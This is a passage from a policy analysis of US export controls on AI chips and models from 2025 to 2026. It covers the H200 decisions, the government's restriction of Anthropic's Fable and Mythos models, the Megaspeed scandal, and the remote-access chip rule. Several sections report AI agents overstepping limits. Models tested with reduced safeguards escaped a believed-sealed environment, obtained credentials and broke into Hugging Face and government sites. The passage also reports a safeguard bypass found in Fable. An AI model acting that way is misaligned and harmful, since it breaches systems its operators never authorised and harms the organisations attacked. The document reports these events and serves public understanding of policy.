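| 4 April 2025, dinner in Florida | 9 April: licence requirement on the H20 | Terms aimed at memory and chip-to-chip speed |
| July, Oval Office | Ban on the H20 lifted | None public |
| August, Oval Office | H20 licences for 15 per cent of revenue | None public |
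| October, request for Blackwell sales | Blackwell left out of the talks with Xi | None public |
| 3 December | 8 December: H200 allowed for 25 per cent | Review of Huawei's system, from one unnamed source |

Huang lost in April and October, so access to Trump did not guarantee him the result he wanted. But Trump had met Huang shortly before each time he loosened a control, and the cabinet members who stopped the Blackwell sale also had access to the president. Legislators, reporters and the departments' engineers had no comparable way to change Trump's mind.

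China could also put pressure on Trump, because it controlled most of the world's supply of rare-earth magnets and he wanted a trade deal. He might therefore have allowed the sales even without Huang. The public record doesn't show how much each influence mattered, but neither was a technical judgement about the chip.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security put Trump's decision into a final rule without asking for public comment. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review an application case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials evidently chose these limits to fit AMD's MI325X, which Trump had also cleared. That chip does 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,307 × 16 = 20,912,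 and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within the limits, while Blackwell chips exceed them.

The rule includes memory speed, which corrects a weakness in the 2023 test, so BIS's technical staff probably helped write the terms after the president chose the chips. The rule also covers only chips already on sale in the United States, which stops Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit the limits.

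An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- **Supply:** Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- **Volume:** The total processing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American users in the same chip.
- **Users:** The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, must screen its own customers and must explain how it will guard the chips. The exporter must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places.
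- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment in the United States.

The volume limit is based on all American sales since the chip came out, so a company could ship a large quantity at once. Khawam puts the maximum at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

The testing condition also helped with the legal problem over the fee. Taiwan makes most of these chips, but the easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip bound for China must first pass through American customs to qualify. The administration imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips at the same performance thresholds, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The government could therefore collect its share as an import tax, which the Constitution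 allows, though critics still question the tariff's legality.

The conditions are weaker once the chips are in China. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that buyers could move the chips elsewhere, and that the most likely customers have links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, but that listing does not by itself bar exports to it. Exporters must certify who will use the chips, but they rely on their customers for much of that information.

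Kessler defended the rule in a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen American technology. BIS estimated that the rule would bring about 100 more applications a year, but the published text does not estimate how much computing power the sales would add in China or what the Chinese military might do with it.

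### Beijing says no

The Chinese government did not respond as Sacks had expected. In 2025 it had told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Transport Topics reported that Beijing was meanwhile preparing incentives of up to $70 billion for its own chipmakers.

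In January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly asked companies to pause H200 orders while they considered making them buy a share of Chinese chips as well. Beijing later gave some large companies conditional approval. But when Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May, Nvidia had not sold any H200s in China, according to Semafor.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China was almost certainly bargaining for better terms. Chinese companies wanted millions of chips, which supports his view. But protecting Huawei would be reason enough for China to refuse the chips, and Washington had also shown in April 2025 that it could cut off a chip without notice. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media that China would import chips "to catch up better" and still develop its own.

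This counts against Sacks's argument about dependence, because Beijing treated dependence on American chips as a danger and limited it. It also delayed the harm opponents feared, since chips Nvidia could not deliver added nothing to China's computing power.

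## 2026: government decisions on AI models

Until 2026 the American government mostly controlled the chips and tools behind artificial intelligence, not the models themselves. The Diffusion Rule would have covered the weights of the strongest models, but BIS wasn't enforcing it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models from the American company Anthropic, about a day after officials heard of a problem with one of them. Over the summer AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into other organisations' systems. The break-ins alarmed far more people than the June problem had, but by the end of September they had led only to a voluntary agreement.

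### A review that companies could refuse

Anthropic built a model, Mythos, that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and kept it from the public because hackers could use it too. By early May the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for such models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign an AI order on 21 May, then cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way" of the American lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. On 2 June he signed a revised version without a ceremony. It cut the government review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

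The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) let a company ask whether an unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the company could give the government up to 30 days' access before any other outsider and work with officials to choose the first "trusted partners" to use it. The NSA's director would decide which models counted, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up.

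Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of new models. But he left departments' existing legal powers intact, so Commerce could still use ECRA. On 12 June, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the administration as relying on voluntary cooperation instead of mandatory safety requirements. Commerce sent its order to Anthropic the same day.

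Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need" to rebuild what it had torn down in its first year, Newsday reported. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as signs that Trump was moving away from giving developers a free hand.

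### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration because it had refused, earlier in 2026, to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government retaliated by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist meant for suppliers that threaten national security. The listing was due to take effect later in the year, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic dezactivează cele mai noi modele de IA*, a Romanian summary of Reuters' reporting. Reuters also reported signs that the dispute was easing in parts of the government by June.

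That history makes it hard to judge the government's motives in June. Fortune reported that the Pentagon fight had deepened hostility to Anthropic among the officials around Trump who handled technology. When Commerce acted, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly backed the move and criticized companies that care about their value before a stock market listing, which Anthropic had filed for.

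The two measures also reflected different fears. Officials blacklisted Anthropic as a danger to the American military, and in June they restricted its models as something foreign militaries would want. Both fears could be justified, but officials never publicly explained how they fit together.

### Four days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that were supposed to stop people from using it for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company spent weeks before the release testing those safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private specialists, for thousands of hours in total. It says none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that would unlock most of the model's hacking skills. Reuters reported that the government had approved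 the release, citing a single unnamed person close to the company, who had an interest in the claim.

Administration officials gave Axios a different account, which The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* summarised. They complained that Anthropic had released its model without waiting for the AI clearinghouse that Trump had ordered. The text of the order gives this complaint little support. Trump set up the clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and gave it no power to approve models. The order's model reviews were voluntary, and officials had until August to design them. However, Anthropic had praised the scheme and then released its model a week later, before any of it existed.

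Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) bases its account of what happened next on more than half a dozen people on different sides. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because hackers might use it against banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day, and also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's top models, not only Anthropic's.

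Politico's source said instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that is right, officials were looking for a problem, whereas in Fortune's version they came across one. Amazon declined to discuss the matter.

Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others met to decide what to do. Lutnick joined Bessent and Cairncross on three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's report. Amodei argued that officials had misunderstood a narrow bypass. Some officials said Anthropic had at first put them off by saying Amodei was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called that account "absolutely false".

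The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. People close to Anthropic said the government first called around noon on Friday and later set a 90-minute deadline. The company received the Commerce letter at 5:21 that afternoon. The 24 hours probably include the officials' own discussions from Thursday onwards. On either account, officials went from a phone call to a worldwide restriction in little more than a day.

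### What Lutnick ordered

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that until further notice it needed a licence to export Fable or Mythos to any destination, or to transfer either to any "foreign person" wherever that person was, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order worked like an is-informed letter. Reporters from two news agencies saw the letter to Anthropic.

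Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign customers from its American ones, and some of its own staff were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper, that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A narrower order, such as one naming the military and intelligence organisations Commerce was worried about, would have caused less disruption abroad.

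### The government's reason and the company's objection

The government said it was worried about diversion. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters read the same letter and concluded that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick named the risk that the law lets him act on but offered no evidence for it. Anthropic also complained that the letter lacked specific details.

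Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass that Amazon found. That would have been a strong reason to act quickly, but Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that nobody in the White House had raised the suspicion with the company and that it blocks access to its products from inside China.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave users almost nothing. After reviewing a demonstration and a written report, the company said the flaws found using the bypass were minor and already known, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It said that no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass, so it had aimed to make each one narrow or difficult and to catch attackers by monitoring. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no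 company could release a new one. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", and had asked for this two days before the letter.

More than 80 cybersecurity specialists and executives, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on 14 June, and the number of signatories later passed 100. Many worked for companies that had just lost access to the model. The signatories argued that the restriction took a good tool away from people who defend networks, and that other models, including the Chinese Kimi 2.7, could do the same work.

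A later test supports the officials' view that American models still had abilities Chinese intelligence could want. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the newer Chinese model Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models finished six or seven times. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results measure the models' underlying ability rather than what a customer could get. They don't settle whether the Amazon bypass exposed much of that ability, which was the point in dispute.

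Officials may also have been worried about more than this bypass. Anthropic had said that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. Fortune found that national security agencies were growing uneasy as Anthropic gave more companies access to Mythos itself, which might explain why Lutnick restricted both models even though Amazon had reported a flaw in the safeguards of only one.

### Is remote use an export?

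Export rules are written for things that move, but Anthropic's customers don't receive a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to computers that run it, usually in the United States, and get answers back. Experts told Reuters that the export regulations do not control this kind of remote access, which raises the question of whether Commerce had the authority to issue its order.

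Commerce seems to have treated the use of a model like showing controlled source code to a foreign visitor, which counts as an export even inside the United States. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a company could then make an export while the model, the server and the user were all in one American city, because the user held a foreign passport. He thinks it is debatable whether existing law supports this. The comparison with source code also looks strained, since the visitor learns how the program works, while somebody who asks Fable a question learns the answer but nothing about how Anthropic built it.

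Lutnick relied on ECRA's authority over emerging technologies essential to national security, a power Commerce had never used, according to an export control expert Reuters consulted. ECRA requires public comment when officials identify such technologies, and a letter to one company leaves no time for it. Anthropic complied, and Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, so the legal questions remained unresolved.

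### Whether CAISI or the NSA had a say

The published accounts don't show whether anyone consulted CAISI or the NSA before Lutnick signed the letter. Fortune, Reuters, Bloomberg and the summaries of Politico's report name Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and Lutnick, along with "other senior officials". Anthropic said it had tested Fable with "the US government" but didn't name an agency. Ten days before the letter, Trump had given the NSA's director the job of deciding which models were dangerous enough to need special handling, but nobody has reported that the director made any finding about Fable.

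The technical finding on record came from Amazon. The report is more credible because Amazon's researchers had the skill to find the bypass, and Jassy, the company's chief executive, had little obvious reason to harm a business Amazon had invested in. But it was still one company's account, and Jassy passed it to a Treasury secretary whose department has no vote on ordinary export licences.

Detailed technical talks came after the decision. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day from 12 June, and on 15 June they went to the Commerce Department, where Cairncross joined them. Officials planned further meetings with the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. British ministers, by contrast, had the NCSC's analysis of Huawei before they announced their decision in January 2020.

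### Release in two steps

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Reddie says the list included large American companies and government agencies, so parts of the government were cleared to use a model from a supplier the government had blacklisted.

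On 30 June Lutnick lifted the rest of the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed to his conditions, which were to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models.

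Anthropic's last promise, to work with the government on its future releases, goes further than the others. Trump had said on 2 June that his order created no duty to get approval for a new model. Anthropic made the promise by the end of that month, while its best products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares. No statute defines what "work with" requires or when the government may refuse a release.

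In the quoted parts of his two later letters, Lutnick doesn't explain what had changed since 12 June. Anthropic may have improved the safeguards, or the engineers may have convinced officials that the bypass was minor. The open letter and the complaints from abroad may also have mattered. Publicity pushed towards loosening the restriction, as it had with encryption in the 1990s, because the people who noticed the restriction were mostly users who had lost something. A licence for a chip sale has no such users at home. But the outcry probably didn't decide the result, because the private talks began before the open letter and the conditions resemble a negotiated settlement.

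Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order proved Washington can cut off foreign customers, including allies, from the best models within days. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep freely downloadable models in reserve, because two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading models and few others could build their own. European satellite makers responded to American controls in the 2000s by designing American parts out of their products, but doing the same with AI models would cost far more.

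### OpenAI's limited release

In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and let only a small group of vetted partners use it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". Under Trump's order, officials and developers were to choose trusted partners together, and OpenAI had called the order an important step. Altman may have expected more say in the choice.

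Officials are not reported to have sent OpenAI a letter or cited a legal power. A request was probably enough, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused one. OpenAI agreed and kept control of the announcement, while Anthropic had to switch off a product already on sale. The voluntary scheme looks less voluntary if companies comply because they have seen what happens after a refusal. The government also held back OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, and this weakens the idea that it acted against Anthropic only out of spite.

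### The summer's break-ins

In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was sealed off. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. In August Meta became the latest company to say that its AI had hacked another firm. OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website. Nextgov reported in September that they had accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department site.

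Newspapers wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski think this understates the companies' responsibility, because the models were following their operators' instructions to find a way through a computer system, and nobody had enforced any limits. They also point out that governments were focusing on the terms on which companies release models. The July failure happened during a test, before any release, and a licence for foreign users would not have prevented it.

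This time the pressure was public, and congressional elections were five weeks away. Former employees of AI companies warned that the technology could threaten humanity's survival. In September Amodei pledged to slow his company's most advanced work, and Trump rebuked him for it on social media. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

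Two official inquiries were open by the end of September. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who had joined Warren in calling for controls on the H20, began looking into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the summer's events can't have prompted its inquiry, though they probably made it more important. A senator can demand answers and the commission can sue a company over unfair or deceptive conduct, but neither inquiry could impose a general limit on what the companies built.

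### The White House accord

Trump, who had called fears of an AI catastrophe "a hoax", had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives on 29 September and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House presented the accord together with an executive order. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

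The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. The signatories agreed that each company should have four things:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

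Companies would also meet to agree on best practice. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text says only that "it may make sense to codify" these steps in law as the technology develops.

This was partly new for the administration, whose officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do outside evaluations because many have links to effective altruism, a movement whose followers often favour slowing AI down. Critics had made a similar complaint about the people behind Biden's chip rules. David Sacks, who attended the lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some of the evaluators had nevertheless met CAISI, the government's own testers, according to Bloomberg.

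The companies gave up less. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators. The accord brought in four more companies and added the board committees, but it lets each company choose its own auditor and doesn't give the government a right to see the results.

### Why the outcry brought no binding limit

Part of the explanation is legal. In June a statute allowed Lutnick to bind a company by letter. No law gave him similar power over a test inside an American company, and Trump had ruled out using his June order to create a licensing system. Congress could have passed a law, but members were campaigning, and OpenAI had disclosed the first break-in only ten weeks earlier. In 1998 Congress took six months to move satellites to the munitions list, even though it already had a defence bill and a list to work with.

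The law can't be the whole explanation, though, because the government had stretched export law in June to cover remote use. It could have tried the same with OpenAI's models, which had caused real break-ins, whereas the Fable bypass had caused no reported harm. Officials were willing to test the limits of their powers against one company that many of them disliked. In September they faced six companies at once. Trump regularly praised those companies' investment and didn't want to endanger their lead over China, and an order that slowed all six would have worked against his own goals.

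The companies also offered Trump a way to avoid blame. Weaver's work on blame avoidance suggests that a politician in his position would look for someone else to take responsibility, and the accord states that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. If another agent breaks into a government website, Trump can say that the companies signed a promise. The companies could show voters and investors that they were acting, without having a regulator who could stop a release. Amodei, who had asked for a law that would let the government block models, also signed, and told reporters afterwards that the technology still had "very real risks".

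Public pressure did influence the president, however. In May he had cancelled a signing ceremony over a voluntary review, but four months later, with an election approaching and voters worried, he endorsed outside audits. The pressure seems to have changed what he would recommend more than what he would require.

### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates for two months. The administration's AI task force set some when it met representatives of the six companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

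| Step in the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Controls on models | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

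These are commitments to set up structures and processes, and a company could meet all of them without changing how it tests a model. Officials and executives also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The White House statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't name the agency that made that assessment.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as still calling the accord nonbinding after the meeting. A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty, and the public would learn of the missed deadline only if the company, the task force or a reporter disclosed it.

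## November 2026: the Megaspeed scandal and the Commerce Department

Jensen Huang signed the White House accord for Nvidia on 29 September 2026. Six weeks later he resigned as chief executive after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, which rents out computing power in South-East Asia and had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. American officials suspected Megaspeed of helping Chinese companies get restricted chips, and some suspected Alice Huang of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies helping Chinese companies get the chips, China denies the intelligence ties, and neither claim has been proved.

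Within 11 days of the resignation, BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad and put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Other departments had reportedly wanted the listing for months.

### Before publicity: an inquiry but no listing

Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, under President Biden, after officials who monitor chip sales noticed suspicious activity. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) takes the later dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

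Business Today's *Howard Lutnick refuses to testify before Congress on Nvidia chip scandal* cites a New York Times report that Nvidia shipped Megaspeed more than $800 million of hardware over eight months while Megaspeed was on Nvidia's own list. That is about a sixth of the $4.8 billion that Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia's advanced chips from June 2024. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the list had covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Outsiders can't check a company's private list the way they can check the Entity List.

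Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also wrote to Commerce's agents in August 2025, after they had declined a meeting. He said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had led him to believe Nvidia could talk to them. This account comes from *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. The Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure, and a person familiar with the inquiry denied that Nvidia had intervened. The timing doesn't show that Teter's approach caused the pause, since prosecutors may ask other investigators to stand back once they take over a case.

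In October 2025 the press reported allegations that Megaspeed was helping get chips to China. The company replied in December that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this.

IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, citing Axios, reports that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since that autumn. When other departments warned Kessler about Megaspeed, he reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." In May 2026, before President Trump's trip to Beijing, Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, sent Lutnick a memo about Megaspeed and Alice Huang. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom had reason to shift the blame to Lutnick.

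The same people said that Lutnick resisted because listing Megaspeed could worsen trade tension with China. That explanation fits his department's record. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The fear of worsening trade tension was reasonable, because China had already used its rare-earth magnets as leverage, but Commerce has not publicly given it as the reason.

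Commerce could have argued that a listing would alert the target of a criminal investigation. That argument would have been weak after June 2025, because agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, and weaker still after the October press reports.

### Bessent against Lutnick

On 5 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List. Lutnick reportedly replied that he didn't know and would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson called the story false and said the two men had "no such conversation".

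Jensen Huang told Nvidia's staff on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he resigned on 12 November. The affair matters to export policy because Alice Huang ran a customer that the government was investigating. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that American officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion.

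On 13 November, Bessent blamed Commerce on television for holding up a listing that four agencies wanted. The Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported that Bessent's deputy had been "pushing this for months". Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who had campaigned for the listing, later also said that State, the Treasury and the Pentagon had supported it, according to Townhall (2026).

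Another of Bessent's claims doesn't match the record. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* quotes him as saying that Trump had made it "very clear" China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. But Trump himself had approved the H200, which has much faster memory than the H100, for China in December 2025. In 2025 Bessent had also praised the government's 15 per cent share of H20 revenue as a model for other industries, so he had not always treated chip sales to China mainly as a danger.

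Democratic legislators told Lutnick to preserve his records, and Republican Senator John Kennedy complained that Commerce had "greenlit" $4 billion of sales to Megaspeed. Kennedy was probably wrong. Before the new rule, BIS did not generally require licences to sell advanced chips to Singapore, so Commerce probably had no applications to approve. If the suspicions about Megaspeed were right, the department failed by not using its power to stop the sales.

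### The rule of 16 November

BIS released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips three days after Bessent's interview, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been unable to buy the best AI chips since 2022, but they could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of such chips as Chinese demand moved there.

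A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre will give companies based in restricted places access to more than 12 million TPP, BIS's measure of processing power. The restricted places are China, 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau. Foreign subsidiaries of companies based there also count.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so under the limit of 12,000,000 TPP a data centre can rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence but needs one for the 758th. TechCrunch rounded this to 750 chips, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The limit is also 757 for H200s, and it is 333 for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of 36,000. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model total 32.4 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit.

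BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share work as a unified whole, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by spreading one training run over three sites. It may still be able to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and use them to run finished models for customers, since that work is easy to divide. The rule will probably restrict training more than running models.

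The duties on suppliers and data centres go further than those in earlier chip rules:

- **Checking customers:** Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If the centre can't or won't say, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.
- **Changes of use:** A data centre that starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the limit needs permission, even if the chips arrived years earlier.
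- **Existing customers:** Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Online shops and social media companies won an exemption from the limit for computing power used only to recommend products or content, as long as BIS is told about it.

Separately, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. They don't need one if the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight notes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. BIS reviews applications for the five countries and for the data centres case by case, so it can still approve them.

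The legal basis for the new requirement is uncertain. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had also supported a bill, not yet passed by Congress, that would give it authority over such rentals. BIS tied the requirement to the chips instead of the service, which may help it in court. Lutnick had taken a similar legal risk in June with his order on Anthropic's models.

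BIS also claims that part of the ban had applied since October 2023, to any Chinese company using more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, a supplier already needed a licence to rent a Chinese company 600 chips in a centre of 1,000, but not 800 chips in a centre of 5,000. The new rule covers the second case. The claim is awkward for Commerce because it implies that officials had left the ban largely unenforced for three years.

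### Who drafted it, and when

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally credit other departments with writing their rules, and WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. Under ECRA, Commerce still had to publish the rule.

Officials probably wrote most of the text before the scandal. BIS released it eight days after Huang's message to his staff, yet it runs to 132 pages and covers chip factories, packaging companies and chip designers as well as data centres. The law firm K&L Gates called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). Commerce had also withdrawn a draft chip rule in March 2026, though that draft may have been quite different.

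There may have been a competing version. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* summarises a New York Times report that Lutnick had been rewriting the chip rules in a way that would weaken them. The New York Times linked this to a data centre in Malaysia that expects to supply a large Chinese technology company from 2027. Its operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. The report alleges a conflict of interest but doesn't establish that the client influenced the draft.

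If the report is right, the scandal decided which of two competing drafts won. Rubio, as national security adviser, runs the council that directed the winning draft, and he had opposed selling Blackwell chips to China a year earlier. However, no dated draft is public, nor is the technical advice behind the figure of 12 million. The concession for recommendation systems and the rule on linked data centres suggest that somebody with engineering knowledge worked on the text.

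### What the licence files showed

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's figures on sales of AI chips to China. Its Republican chair, Brian Mast, had said a week earlier that he had confidence in Lutnick. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked for permission to sell 3.4 million chips, and Commerce approved more than 879,000, about 26 per cent. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Goel lists four of the buyers, all of which the Pentagon says have links to the Chinese military:

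| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

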